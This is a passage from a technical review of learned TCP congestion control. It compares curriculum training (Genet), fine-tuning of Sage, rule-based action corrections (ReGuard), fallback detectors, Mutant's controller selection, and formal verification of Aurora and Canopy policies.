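| Heavy random loss | 30 | 5 | 80 | 50 | −25 |

Selecting links by the gap to the best possible result would favour the first link, although neither controller comes close to that result there. Genet would choose the second. It would also skip the third, where the policy could still improve a great deal, because Cubic does even worse there. Xia and colleagues observed this problem when they used Cubic as the reference, since their policy rarely fell behind Cubic on links with random loss. They suggest comparing the policy with several hand-written controllers and using the largest gap.

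A test of whether the gap predicts improvement used a partly trained congestion control policy and 73 random configurations. Adding a configuration to the training tended to improve the policy more when the gap to the hand-written controller was larger. The gap to the optimum predicted improvement less well. The test used only one such policy, so these relationships could be stronger or weaker at other stages of training.

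### The search and the training mix

Measuring the gap for every configuration would take too long, so Genet searches with Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the gaps measured so far, uses it to pick a configuration where the gap is likely to be large or is still very uncertain, and then updates the model with the new measurement. By default, Genet tries 15 configurations, which means running each controller on 150 links. In the researchers' tests, the largest gap found in 15 tries was almost as large as the largest among 100 random configurations.

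Genet then draws 30% of the training links from the chosen configuration and 70% from the previous mix. After ten more training updates, it starts a new search from scratch, since the policy's weak points may have changed. It stops after changing the mix nine times.

Each change dilutes the earlier material. After n changes, the original wide range accounts for a share of 0.7ⁿ:

| Changes to the mix | Share from the original range |
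|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 6 | 12% |
| 9 | 4% |

Xia and colleagues put the original range's final share of training at about 10%, which is higher than their formula gives. At either share, the policy could lose abilities it learned early on (forgetting), but they report only mild effects. Reserving a minimum share for the original range, a common safeguard, made the results worse.

### Results for congestion control

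The congestion control policy trained with Genet achieved 14 to 24% more reward than policies trained by ordinary random sampling when tested on 200 new links from the full range of network conditions. The ordinary policies had trained on the small, medium and full ranges, and none was clearly best. The small range was easier to train on but covered few of the test conditions, and training on the full range went poorly even though it covered them all. The ordinary policies still achieved less reward than the Genet policy after their training was doubled.

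Genet also outperformed ordinary training on recorded traces. When both methods could train on some of the recordings, Genet's reward was 17 to 18% higher, regardless of the proportion of recordings in the ordinary training. It remained ahead when both methods trained only on synthetic links. Reward subtracts penalties for latency and loss and can be negative, so these percentages do not translate directly into faster transfers.

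Xia and colleagues then ran the policy on three live Internet paths, at least five times each:

| | BBR | Cubic | Genet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1, throughput | 164.2 Mbps | 158.2 Mbps | 180.5 Mbps |
| Path 1, reward | −36 | 104 | 152 |
| Path 2, throughput | 0.21 Mbps | 0.21 Mbps | 0.20 Mbps |
| Path 2, reward | −1,721 | −4,273 | −3,178 |
| Path 3, throughput | 5.40 Mbps | 6.63 Mbps | 4.91 Mbps |
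| Path 3, reward | −706 | −719 | −440 |

Path 1 was faster than any link in training, yet the policy did best there. On Path 3 it earned the highest reward despite having the lowest throughput, because it kept delay and loss down. An operator who cared mostly about throughput would have preferred Cubic.

The paper's text says the policy fell behind on Path 3 because the queue was deeper than any in training, but its figures show the policy falling behind BBR on Path 2. Nine tenths of the policy's latency measurements there were below 6.4 seconds. At 0.2 Mbps, 6.4 seconds of data is only about 105 packets of 1,500 bytes, well within the training range of up to 200 packets. An unusually deep queue is therefore unlikely to explain the result on Path 2.

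Training may also be unable to close some gaps. Aurora has to wait for perhaps 10 to 50 acknowledgements before it can compute its next measurements, while Cubic and BBR can respond to each one. At 100 Mbps, 10 to 50 packets arrive in 1.2 to 6 ms. If the capacity falls to 1 Mbps, they take 120 to 600 ms, so Aurora responds most slowly when the queue is growing fastest. Genet could keep adding links with such drops to the training without much benefit.

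Xia and colleagues designed Genet to improve performance within the training range, and they promise nothing for links far beyond it, such as a 1 Gbps link after training at up to 100 Mbps. Their congestion control simulator also has no property that describes competing flows. Genet therefore searched for harder links but not for harder competing traffic, although the earlier Remy experiments had found that a wrong assumption about the number of senders hurt performance more than a wrong assumption about link speed.

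### Retraining Sage on difficult links

Genet trains a policy from random initial weights. An operator who already has a trained controller would more likely fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on links where it fails. Fine-tuning helped Orca on one difficult capacity trace, but improving a controller on difficult links can still make it perform worse on others.

Hè and colleagues fine-tuned Sage on difficult scenarios, using one source of scenarios in one version and five in another, including ReGuard's own search. They also tried a curriculum generated with Genet. On the lossy link where Sage's throughput had been 94% below BBR's, fine-tuning recovered only part of the shortfall, and it lowered throughput on the normal traces. Across the retraining methods, the gap on normal traces grew to about 15 times its original size in the worst case, which would take it from 1.7% to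 roughly 25%.

Hè and colleagues attribute the damage to shared weights. A neural network has no separate set of weights for lossy links that training could change on its own. The effect of one small training step can be written as

change in J_normal ≈ η · (∇J_normal · ∇J_hard)

where J is the expected reward on normal or hard links, η is the step size, and ∇J lists how the reward would change with each weight. The dot product is positive if the same adjustments help on both kinds of link. If it is negative, every step that improves the hard links makes the normal ones worse.

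A simple policy shows how this can happen. Suppose its action is a = 0.1 − wL − D, where L measures recent loss, D measures queueing delay, and w is the only weight that training can change. A positive action raises the sending rate.

| Situation | L | D | Action with w = 1 | Action with w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random loss, no queue | 0.3 | 0 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Small buffer overflowing | 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.25 | +0.05 |

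Training on random loss alone would move w towards 0, since slowing down in response to random loss wastes capacity. The policy would then also speed up when a small buffer overflows, causing more loss. Sage's network has far more weights and inputs and could in principle distinguish random loss from buffer overflow, but it needs training examples of both to learn or preserve the distinction.

The fine-tuning sets that Hè and colleagues describe contain only difficult or random scenarios. Even the set that combines five sources leaves out the normal traces, so training did not penalise a loss of performance on them. Adding normal traces would be an obvious safeguard, but the experiment did not test it. The results therefore show that fine-tuning on difficult scenarios can do serious damage, but not that the damage is unavoidable.

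### Whether the comparison is fair to Genet

Genet was designed for policies that learn by trial and error. If BBR does better than the policy on a link because it sends faster, the policy can learn this by trying higher sending rates.

Hè and colleagues instead retrained Sage offline, following the procedure of Mowgli, a 2025 system that learns from existing recordings how to set video rates. They recorded Sage on the difficult scenarios and continued its training on those recordings. Where Sage fails by sending too little, however, its own recordings contain few examples of a suitable rate, and offline training tends to avoid actions that are absent from the data. Sage was originally trained on recordings of many hand-written controllers, some of which presumably did well where others failed. ReGuard had already run BBR, Cubic and NewReno on the same difficult links, so recordings of those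 runs could have supplied the missing examples.

Hè and colleagues ran Genet for 20 rounds, twice as many as in the original work. The extra rounds gave Genet more chances to find useful links, but they may also have increased forgetting. If each round replaced 30% of the training mix, only about 0.1% of the mix would still come from the original range after 20 rounds. Hè and colleagues report the 15-fold increase for the retraining methods as a group, so it cannot be attributed to Genet in particular.

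Offline training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because retraining also harmed two controllers that had learned by trial and error. The gap on normal traces grew by up to 24% for Pensieve, which selects video quality, and by up to 81% for Park, which distributes jobs among servers. Park's absolute increase was small, from 0.29% to about 0.53%. The much larger damage to Sage is therefore good evidence about fine-tuning an offline controller on its own failures, but much weaker evidence about Genet as Xia and colleagues designed it. A fairer test would train one Aurora policy from the start with Genet and another with random sampling, then use ReGuard to search for the worst cases of each.

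## Correcting or replacing the policy while it runs

Retraining changes a policy's weights, so it can alter the policy's behaviour on every link. Other designs keep the weights fixed and intervene during the connection. Some switch the flow to a hand-written controller when a test suggests the policy is unreliable. Others choose between controllers many times a second, or correct individual actions and otherwise let the policy run.

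### Cubic's role in Orca

A fallback is a hand-written controller that takes over when a test shows that the learned one is unreliable. Orca runs Cubic continuously, but not as a fallback. According to *Canopy* (2024), the learned policy periodically corrects Cubic's window, and Orca doesn't test whether the corrections are sensible.

In one trace from Yang and colleagues, the policy kept cutting Cubic's window by more than half. A fallback would have set the action to 0, leaving that window unchanged. Orca already contains Cubic but lacks a test that would trigger the fallback. Such a test is hard to design because the delay readings at that moment showed no sign of a fault.

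### Detecting an unreliable policy

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed three such tests and tried them on Pensieve, the learned controller that selects video quality, with a simple hand-written rule called Buffer-Based as the fallback. They did not try the tests on a congestion controller, and it is unclear whether anyone has since.

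Novelty detection checks whether current conditions resemble those the policy was trained on. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around most of the training data and classifies each new sample as inside or outside. Rotman and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of the last ten throughput measurements, and combined these pairs from several successive steps into one sample. Buffer-Based took over only after three consecutive samples fell outside the boundary.

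A policy may still act well on unfamiliar inputs, in which case switching is unnecessary. The other two tests therefore look at outputs. For policy disagreement, Rotman and colleagues trained five copies of Pensieve on the same data, starting from different random weights. Each copy gives every video quality a probability. The test drops the two copies furthest from the average and adds up how far the remaining three are from their average p̄:

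U = Σᵢ D(pᵢ‖p̄), where D(p‖q) = Σ p · ln(p/q)

Suppose there are only two qualities, low and high. If all three copies give the low quality a probability of 0.9, the disagreement is 0. If they give it probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, respectively, the disagreement is 0.74.

Value disagreement uses one policy and five networks that estimate its future reward. The calculation is similar but uses plain distances between numbers. For example, estimates of 40, 41 and 42 have a disagreement of 2, while 10, 40 and 70 have a disagreement of 60.

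Rotman and colleagues used two sets of recordings from mobile networks and four synthetic data sets. They trained Pensieve on each set and tested it on all six, which gave 6 matched and 30 mismatched combinations. Pensieve beat Buffer-Based in every matched combination. Adding any of the three tests lowered Pensieve's score in these combinations, because the tests sometimes triggered a switch to Buffer-Based on familiar networks, but the score stayed above Buffer-Based's. The researchers set the thresholds so that all three tests lowered the score by the same amount in the matched combinations.

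In the mismatched combinations, Pensieve usually did worse than Buffer-Based and sometimes worse than choosing the video quality at random. All three tests improved its worst, mean and median scores. Novelty detection gave the highest worst-case and mean scores, and value disagreement gave the highest single score. Policy disagreement did much worse, with a mean still below that of random choice.

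Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five copies learned different but equally good policies. Such copies disagree even on familiar networks, so a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms there also misses real problems. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

### Using these tests on congestion control

Video players choose a quality every few seconds, whereas Sage acts every 10 ms and Orca every 20 ms. The times that Rotman and colleagues measured would take up a much larger part of these intervals:

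| Test | Time per decision | Share of Sage's interval | Share of Orca's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detection | 0.5 ms | 5% | 2.5% |
| Policy disagreement | 3 ms | 30% | 15% |
| Value disagreement | 4 ms | 40% | 20% |

Sage's computation already takes about 41% of its interval, so adding value disagreement would bring the total to about 81% on comparable hardware. Novelty detection would be much easier to add.

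The disagreement tests could also miss a flow stuck at a low rate. They trigger a switch when the disagreement varies strongly over the last five steps, regardless of its size. A stuck flow produces nearly the same measurements in every interval, so even a large disagreement would hardly vary. A version for congestion control would need to check the size of the disagreement as well.

Novelty detection can miss the same failure, because an underused link gives readings that also occur on healthy links in training. Adding throughput to the detector's inputs doesn't solve this, since a delivery rate of 20 Mbps is ordinary for Sage whether the link can carry 20 Mbps or 100 Mbps. An outdated minimum RTT is also hard to detect if the policy trained on long queues, which produce the same ratio of minimum to current RTT. A detector that used the sequence of measurements might pick out a jump in RTT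 that didn't follow a rise in the sending rate, but this is untested.

### When a fallback helps

Even an accurate detector is useful only if the fallback does better than the policy on the link where it takes over. In the earlier example of 1,000 transfers, 990 run at 95 Mbps and ten collapse to 6 Mbps. If the fallback would reach 85 Mbps on any of these links and the detector catches eight of the ten collapses, the eight correct switches gain 79 Mbps each, or 632 Mbps in total. Each needless switch loses 10 Mbps, so average throughput improves only if the detector raises at most 63 false alarms among the 990 good transfers. If the fallback reaches just 20 Mbps on the links where the policy collapses, the limit falls to 11 false alarms. An operator who cares mainly about the rare collapses might accept more false alarms.

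The fallback can also be worse than the policy. In the random-loss experiment by Mazilu and colleagues, a detector that classed heavy loss as unfamiliar would have replaced a working policy with Cubic or BBR, both of which did worse. But in their experiment with changing RTTs, switching to Cubic would have helped all three learned controllers. Therefore, no single fallback is safe for every unfamiliar link.

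The handover itself can waste capacity, since the fallback starts from the flow's current window. Suppose Cubic takes over on the example link of 100 Mbps and 40 ms with a window of 48 packets, and starts a new curve there with W_max at 48 and K at 0. The time it needs to reach the 333 packets that fill the link is

t = ∛((333 − 48) / 0.4) ≈ 8.9 seconds

If Cubic instead doubled its window every round trip, as TCP does at the start of a connection, it would pass 333 packets after three round trips. That is much faster but risks filling a small buffer when other flows are present. A detector that repeatedly switched back and forth would add this penalty each time.

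### Mutant's choice among hand-written controllers

*Mutant* (Pappone, Sacco and Esposito, 2025) uses learning only to choose which hand-written controller runs. The prototype supports 11 controllers from the Linux kernel, including Cubic, Vegas and version 2 of BBR. It normally chooses from a pool of six, every 10 ms.

Mutant makes this choice with a contextual bandit, a learning method that takes the current measurements into account and observes only the result of the option it picks. Each controller gets the score

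score = θ · z + √(2 ln t / n)

where z summarises the current measurements, θ is a set of learned weights for that controller, t is the number of steps so far and n is the number of steps the controller has run. The first term estimates the reward. The second is a bonus for controllers with little recent evidence. After 1,000 steps, the bonus is 0.17 for a controller that has run 500 times and 0.83 for one that has run 20 times. The less-used controller can therefore win even if its estimated reward is much lower.

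This exploration reduces performance most in short flows. Ignoring the measurements for simplicity, suppose that one controller earns a reward of 0.9 and the other five each earn 0.4. In a two-minute flow of 12,000 steps, the rule gives about 320 steps, or under 3%, to the worse controllers. In a one-second flow of 100 steps, it gives them about half. Unlike passive monitoring, however, trying another controller can reveal capacity that the current one leaves unused.

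Mutant's reward is a ratio of delivery rate to delay, similar to Sage's, divided by the best ratio that recent measurements suggest is possible. A change detector discards old measurements when throughput or RTT shifts, which gives Mutant a way to avoid the outdated reference values that can mislead Orca.

### Switching every 10 milliseconds

Mutant saves the departing controller's internal variables and restores them when that controller returns. The next controller takes over the current window, so the flow doesn't restart from a small one. But saved variables can become outdated. If BBR last ran before a route change, for example, its stored capacity estimate describes the old path.

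Some hand-written rules also need more than one step to work. Version 3 of BBR, for instance, needs at least 200 ms, or 20 of Mutant's steps, to renew its RTT estimate. If other controllers keep a queue in the buffer during that time, BBR won't measure the base RTT.

The short steps also make rewards harder to assign. On a path with an RTT of 40 ms, acknowledgements that arrive during one step confirm data that the sender transmitted about four steps earlier, perhaps under another controller. Pappone and colleagues nevertheless found that 10 ms worked best. They counted how often Mutant ranked in the top 10% of controllers for a given network:

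| Step length | Share of tests in the top 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 14% |
| 1 ms | 35% |
| 10 ms | 56% |
| 100 ms | 52% |
| 500 ms | 21% |
| 1 s | 13% |

Steps of 100 ms did almost as well, so an operator could probably reduce the number of switches without losing much performance.

### The pool of controllers

Mutant's performance also depended on the size of the pool. It reached the top 10% in 20% of tests with one controller, 71% with six and 43% with all 11. A larger pool requires more exploration. With the same default settings, Mutant apparently scored 71% in this experiment and 56% in the step-length experiment, so small differences within either experiment mean little.

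Mutant picks the six controllers separately for each network, before the flow starts, in 100 rounds of trials. After each phase, the selection algorithm accepts a controller that is clearly among the best or rejects one that clearly isn't. Pappone and colleagues prove that the probability of picking the wrong pool is at most

2n² · exp(−(T − n) / (8LH))

where n is the number of controllers and T the number of trials. L is about 4.7 for 100 trials, and H increases as the controllers' rewards get closer together. H cannot be below 11 here if rewards lie between 0 and 1. With 11 controllers and 100 trials, the bound is therefore at least 195. Since a probability never exceeds 1, the theorem guarantees nothing at these settings, and the evidence for the selection method is experimental. Pools that the algorithm selected did better than random pools or pools mixed from different types of controller.

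This dependence on earlier trials weakens the claim that Mutant can handle unseen conditions. A sender on the Internet can't usually run 100 trials on a path before using it, and the path may change afterwards. A pool chosen on a loss-free link might leave out the controllers that perform best under random loss. Mutant also uses a pretrained neural network to compress 55 measurements into the 16 numbers in z. On an unfamiliar link, this compression could lead Mutant to choose a poor controller, although it would still be one of the hand-written ones.

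### Mutant's results

Pappone and colleagues tested Mutant on emulated wired links of 12 to 96 Mbps and on recordings of 4G and 5G networks. It was consistently among the best controllers and sometimes beat every member of its pool. This is possible because the best controller can change during a connection.

On live paths within the United States and between the United States and Europe, Mutant kept throughput high, and its delay was 3.85% lower than BBR's and 3.60% lower than the average for Sage, Orca and two other learned controllers. These margins are small, and Mutant had the advantage of a pool chosen for each path. Each run lasted 30 seconds, with ten repetitions.

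To measure the effect on other traffic, the researchers compared each controller's throughput alone with its throughput next to Mutant on an emulated cellular link. Harm is the lost share:

h = (throughput alone − throughput with Mutant) / throughput alone

The values ranged from 0.09 to 0.31, including in a test with two Mutant flows. If a flow can fill the link alone, an equal split between two flows gives 0.5, so Mutant took less than an equal share by this measure. The results cover only one emulated link, and Mutant could still be unfair elsewhere, especially as its reward has no fairness term.

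*PolicyCache* (2026) takes learning during the connection further by learning the sending policy itself within a single flow, using a small tree-based model, exploration and switching between models. Because the policy isn't learned from other networks, its performance can't suffer from a mismatch between them and the current one. But each flow has to provide its own training data, and a short flow provides little. *PolicyCache* reports high throughput, low delay and fair sharing on emulated and real networks.

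### ReGuard's corrections of single actions

ReGuard keeps the learned policy in control and corrects it only in states that resemble known failures. Hè and colleagues take the scenarios that ReGuard's search found and compare Sage's actions in them with those of the most successful reference controller. They label each state "back off" if Sage was too aggressive, "push harder" if it was too cautious, and "abstain" if the difference was small or its direction unclear.

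A rule-learning program then looks for combinations of measurements that predict the labels. It expresses high and low values relative to Sage's behaviour on normal traces. These are three of the rules for Sage, all with the answer "push harder":

| Conditions | Situation |
|---|---|
| Rise in loss and minimum recent loss in the top 5%, RTT in the lowest quarter, delivery rate in the lowest tenth | Sage has slowed sharply after losses, although delay is low |
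| Maximum and minimum recent loss in the lowest quarter, maximum and average delivery rates in the lowest tenth | Losses have subsided, but Sage is still slow |
| Current rate, its growth and the average rate in the lowest tenth, rate relative to its maximum in the lowest quarter | Sage is recovering slowly |

An engineer can read these conditions and judge whether they make sense, which isn't possible with Sage's weights. At each step, ReGuard checks the rules against Sage's current inputs. It adds a fixed amount Δ to the action for "push harder", subtracts Δ for "back off" and leaves the action unchanged for "abstain".

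Limiting the size of each correction does not limit the combined effect of many. The following example assumes that the action is the ratio of the new window to the old one, as in Sage's recordings, and that Δ is 0.01. If Sage would otherwise hold its window steady, "push harder" enlarges it by 1% every 10 ms. At that rate, a window of 19 packets, Sage's average in the second after the plotted drop from 150 to 5 Mbps, would reach 333 packets in about 2.9 seconds. If Sage were shrinking its window by 2% per step, however, the same correction would only slow the decline.

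### How much the rules recovered

The first set of rules removed 80% of Sage's performance gap on new scenarios of the same kind as those that had produced the rules. Hè and colleagues then repeated the search against the protected controller. In each round, they added the new failures to the old ones and relearned all the rules from scratch, so that later rules would not conflict with earlier ones.

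| Version of Sage | Mean gap found by the search |
|---|---|
| Unprotected | 63.8% |
| After one round | 15.3% |
| After two rounds | 3.8% |
| After three rounds | 3.8% |

Repeating the search is a demanding check because it looks for failures the current rules miss. The first-round rules also removed 90% of the gap on scenarios from Gilad and colleagues' search method and 99% on scenarios from Genet. Rules learned from scenarios with larger gaps generally gave better protection.

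The gap on normal traces fell by a third, from about 1.7% to 1.1%, whereas retraining Sage had increased it. Hè and colleagues also applied the rules to Pensieve, which removed 85% of the gap in the first round and 19% of the gap on normal traces. The detectors that Rotman and colleagues tested had lowered Pensieve's score on familiar networks. The two studies used different data and comparisons, but the contrast suggests that correcting a few actions can do less harm in familiar conditions than replacing the whole policy.

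Protection adds a modest amount of computation. Decisions took an average of 41.4% of Sage's 10 ms interval without it and 47.6 to 50.1% with it, an increase of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 ms. These averages do not show how often a decision missed its deadline.

### Failures that the rules may miss

ReGuard can learn a correction only where one of its references did better than Sage. On links with heavy random loss like those in the Sussex experiment, Cubic and BBR would provide little guidance. The final gap of 3.8% applies only to the conditions and references used in the search, so Sage's remaining failures could be larger.

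Some of the rules could also cause new failures. The second rule in the table, for example, has no condition on RTT. If a loss-free link were so slow that its delivery rate was always in the lowest tenth, the rule would keep steering Sage toward faster sending even after the link was full, until losses began. Other rules or Sage's own actions might counteract this, and the better results on normal traces show that such errors did not outweigh the rules' benefits there. A test on very slow links with deep buffers would show whether these errors occur.

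Competing flows present a similar risk. If 50 Sage flows share a 100 Mbps link equally, each gets 2 Mbps, which may well be in the lowest tenth of Sage's normal delivery rates. The second rule could then prompt all 50 to speed up, although each already has its fair share. Hè and colleagues did not test this case.

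## Proving limits on what the policy can do

ReGuard's rules correct only failures that resemble those its search has found. Formal verification treats the trained neural network as a fixed mathematical function and tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a specified set, including inputs that never occurred in training. One such property is that the congestion window does not grow when queueing delay is high.

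### Proofs and tests

Engineers might test this rule by running the policy at queueing delays of 80, 90 and 100 ms and find that the window never grew, but it could still grow at 87 ms. A verifier searches the whole range for a counterexample, an input for which the policy breaks the rule. If it proves that none exists, the rule holds at every value in the range, including 87 ms. If it finds one, engineers can inspect it or use it in training.

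The search is possible because a neural network consists of simple arithmetic. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in the networks that are easiest to verify, replaces a negative result with 0. Such a neuron is either on or off, and once the verifier fixes the state of every neuron, the network becomes a linear formula. Aurora's 48 hidden neurons have 2⁴⁸ combinations of states, or about 280 trillion. Verifiers exclude most combinations in large groups, but in the worst case search time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

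Kazak, Barrett and colleagues were apparently the first to verify a learned congestion controller, in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (2019). They called the controller Custard. It was probably an early version of Aurora, since the paper they cite for it, *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), presents Aurora.

The researchers used their tool, Verily, to check whether Custard, alone on a link, could stay forever at a rate far below capacity, like the hypothetical 6 Mbps sender described earlier. In such a state, the policy would receive the same input in every interval and never change its rate. Verily found no such state at any latency up to 100 ms, and each query took about a minute. The proof rules out only a rate that never changes, so it doesn't cover a sender that alternates between 5.9 and 6.1 Mbps, which would waste just as much of a fast link.

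### whiRL's results for Aurora

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) checked four properties of Aurora with a new tool, whiRL. The verifier could not handle the smooth curve used by Aurora's original neurons, so the researchers replaced them with on-off neurons and retrained the network. The retrained network earned similar rewards, but the results apply only to this variant, not to the published weights.

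In all four properties, latency stays within 1% of its minimum and hardly changes. "Clear" means that every packet arrives. "Heavy loss" means a sending ratio of at least 2, so at most half of the packets arrive. This can happen when a sender badly overloads a link with a tiny buffer.

| Conditions in the last ten intervals | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The rate eventually changes | No violation found in up to 10 steps |
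| Clear | The rate eventually rises | Violated |
| Heavy loss | The rate falls immediately | Violated |
| Heavy loss | The rate eventually falls | No violation found in up to 8 steps |

In the first violation, the policy kept lowering its rate on a clear link until it reached the minimum, and stayed there. In the second, it held its rate steady despite high and fluctuating loss. Aurora's training may have included little loss of this kind. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) reports that Aurora's starting rates in training led mostly to low congestion.

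To check several decisions in sequence, whiRL joins copies of the network into one larger network. Each copy receives the previous copy's history, shifted by one interval and with a new measurement added. A violation that can repeat forever appears as a loop of histories in which the policy breaks the requirement at every point. For example, if the measurements alternate between x and y, the history x, y, x, y becomes y, x, y, x and then returns to x, y, x, y.

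Each added copy of the network multiplies the possible combinations of neuron states by up to 2⁴⁸. For the fourth property, the three-step search took seconds, the eight-step search took hours, and the researchers stopped the nine-step search after 24 hours.

whiRL contains no detailed model of the link, so it may include sequences of measurements that no real link could produce. A proof remains valid despite these extra sequences, but a counterexample might be impossible in practice. The falling rate on a clear link looks realistic, because any sender far below capacity measures a steady latency and no loss.

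Eliyahu and colleagues caution that their negative results depend on the training data and how long training lasted. When they checked the policy during training, the two properties without violations already passed after the first of seven training episodes, and the other two failed throughout. More training of the same kind would therefore probably not have fixed the two failures.

### Proofs for runs of any length

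Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed the limit on the number of steps. Their method, k-induction, tries to prove that k violations in a row are impossible from any starting point. If it succeeds, an endless violation is also impossible, because it would contain k violations in a row.

A proof with k = 5, which took about 4.5 hours, showed that under persistently poor conditions Aurora must lower its rate in at least one of any five successive decisions. The property doesn't specify how large the cut must be, so four increases of 2.5% followed by a cut of 0.1% would satisfy it and still raise the rate by about 10%.

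They also proved that Aurora eventually speeds up under excellent conditions, which appears to contradict whiRL's counterexample, and the conflict remains unresolved. The two teams may have verified different networks, since Amir and colleagues used a single hidden layer of 48 neurons, while the original Aurora has layers of 32 and 16. Slightly different definitions of the property could also explain the conflict.

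In another experiment, Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until their rewards were similar, then searched for lossy conditions in which each copy failed to slow down. Some copies failed only when the highest sending ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest. For others, failure depended on the absolute size of the ratios. Copies with similar training rewards can therefore behave differently on links outside the training range.

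### Canopy's bounds on the window

A yes-or-no answer about whether a policy satisfies a rule gives training little guidance, because a policy that nearly satisfies the rule gets the same answer as one that badly breaks it. Canopy, which Yang and colleagues first released as C3 in 2024, measures how much of the policy's possible output satisfies a rule and adds that measure to Orca's reward. The later version keeps this combination of training and verification, but the figures below are from the 2024 version.

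Canopy's network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The verifier passes a box, which is a set of ranges for the uncertain inputs, through the network instead of searching through the neurons' states exactly. The resulting output range is guaranteed to contain every possible result, but it may also contain results that cannot occur.

Yang and colleagues express queueing delay on a scale from 0 to 1. If it has been at least 0.75 for several steps, the window must not grow, and if it has been at most 0.25, the window must not shrink. Suppose the policy is a single neuron that receives the delays from the last two intervals:

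a = 0.3 + 0.4d₁ − 0.8d₂

For the high-delay rule, both inputs lie between 0.75 and 1, so each range has its centre at 0.875 and extends 0.125 to either side. The output range follows from

centre = 0.3 + 0.4 · 0.875 − 0.8 · 0.875 = −0.05

half-width = 0.4 · 0.125 + 0.8 · 0.125 = 0.15

The action therefore lies between −0.20 and 0.10. If the previous window and Cubic's proposed window are both 600 packets, Orca's formula gives a new window of 455 to 689 packets, a change of −145 to +89. The rule being checked permits no increase.

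The score is the share of the output range that the rule permits, here 145 / (145 + 89), or 0.62. If training lowered the constant in the formula from 0.3 to 0.2, the action would range from −0.30 to 0, all of which the rule permits, so the score would rise to 1.

The training reward combines this score with Orca's ordinary reward:

R = (1 − λ) · R_Orca + λ · R_verifier

R_verifier is the average of the high-delay and low-delay scores, and Yang and colleagues set its weight, λ, to 0.25. With an ordinary reward of 0.90, a high-delay score of 0.62 and a low-delay score of 1, the total reward is 0.75 · 0.90 + 0.25 · 0.81, or about 0.88. Any range wholly outside the permitted one scores 0, however far outside it is. When adding packets is not permitted, a policy that always adds one therefore scores no better than one that always adds 500.

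For a single neuron, the calculated range is exact. In a larger network it can be too wide because the method ignores how neurons' outputs depend on each other. If two neurons output the same delay d and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0. But if d is between 0.75 and 1, the method calculates a range of −0.25 to 0.25. Cutting the input range into five equal slices narrows this to −0.05 to 0.05. Canopy uses five slices in training and 50 in evaluation.

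### The share of inputs certified

Yang and colleagues tested Canopy and their own copy of Orca on 22 emulated capacity traces, 18 of them synthetic and four recorded on real networks. At every decision, the verifier checked all 50 slices of the high-delay and low-delay ranges.

| | Canopy | Orca |
|---|---|---|
| Slices certified, high delay | 54–69% | 24–44% |
| Slices certified, low delay | 67–75% | 14–43% |
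| Decisions with all slices certified, high delay | 50–66% | 2.2 to 3.6 times fewer |
| Decisions with all slices certified, low delay | 62–71% | 1.8 to 6.5 times fewer |

Canopy satisfied the rules much more often than Orca, but it did not prove that the controller always obeys them. At Orca's default of 50 decisions per second, about 17 to 25 decisions each second lacked a complete certificate for the high-delay rule. Some of these may still have obeyed the rule, since the calculated ranges can be too wide.

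A separately trained version of Canopy had to change its window by no more than 1% when the delay reading changed by up to 5%. The verifier fully certified this for 44 to 70% of decisions, compared with under 5% for Orca. When the researchers added random noise of up to 5% to the delay reading, Orca's use of the link fell by up to 18%, and Canopy's by at most 2%.

Ordinary training did not improve Orca's compliance with the delay rules. Its verifier score fell as its reward rose, evidently because it had learned to earn more reward in ways that broke the rules more often.

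### Effects on delay and link use

With buffers of 5 × BDP, the Canopy model trained on the delay rules had a 95th-percentile queueing delay 29 to 78% below Orca's. With buffers of 1 × BDP, the reduction was 7 to 38%. Canopy's link utilization was 7.5% lower than Orca's on highly variable links with deep buffers, though Yang and colleagues describe the two models' utilization as comparable. They attribute the gap to Canopy reacting only after the queue drains below the low-delay threshold. With the smaller buffers, Canopy used 0.1 to 5% more of the link than Orca and lost 18 to 30% fewer packets.

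Making training stricter by raising λ from 0.25 to 0.75 cut delay by a further 42% but lowered link use by 10.1%. Verification also slowed training almost fivefold, from 29.6 to 6.2 epochs per second.

### From one decision to a whole connection

Each certificate covers a range of delays, but the verifier keeps throughput, loss and the other inputs at their latest measured values. The proof therefore applies to one moment, and a different loss rate in the next interval requires a new proof. It also covers some combinations of inputs that no link could produce. Because the smoothed RTT is fixed, a box can combine a very long queueing delay with an RTT that shows an empty queue. A failure on such a combination still lowers the training score. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that boxes can be imprecise and suggest more complex shapes or more carefully chosen slices, which would take more computation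 or a better sampling method.

A certificate also applies to the measured delay, which may differ from the true delay. After a flow moves to a longer route, an outdated minimum RTT can make the route's extra delay look like a long queue. The high-delay rule would then forbid the increase in sending rate that the flow needs, and even a perfectly certified controller could not recover until its minimum RTT estimate changed.

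The low-delay rule also does not ensure that a flow uses the link. It forbids shrinking the window but does not require growing it, so the flow described earlier, stuck at 48 packets on a link that needs 333, satisfies the rule at every step. Designers could require growth instead, but they would then have to choose how much and when it should stop.

Fairness needs yet another rule, because two flows that hold 80% and 20% of a link behind a long queue both satisfy the high-delay rule if they keep their windows constant. The high-delay rule also prevents the smaller flow from growing while the delay stays high. Cubic can keep a deep buffer nearly full, so a sender that follows the rule might lose most of its share to Cubic, much as Astraea did.

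In response to the general problem of choosing properties, Yang and colleagues say that designers can supply any rule relating recent inputs to the next action. The current system cannot handle rules about sequences of actions, because these require a model of how the network responds, and such models usually rest on strong assumptions. They also argue that limiting the error noise causes in each decision makes a gradual build-up less likely. This is reasonable, but 50 successive upward errors of 1% could still increase a window by 64% in one second. Their noise tests are better evidence on this point than the certificate.

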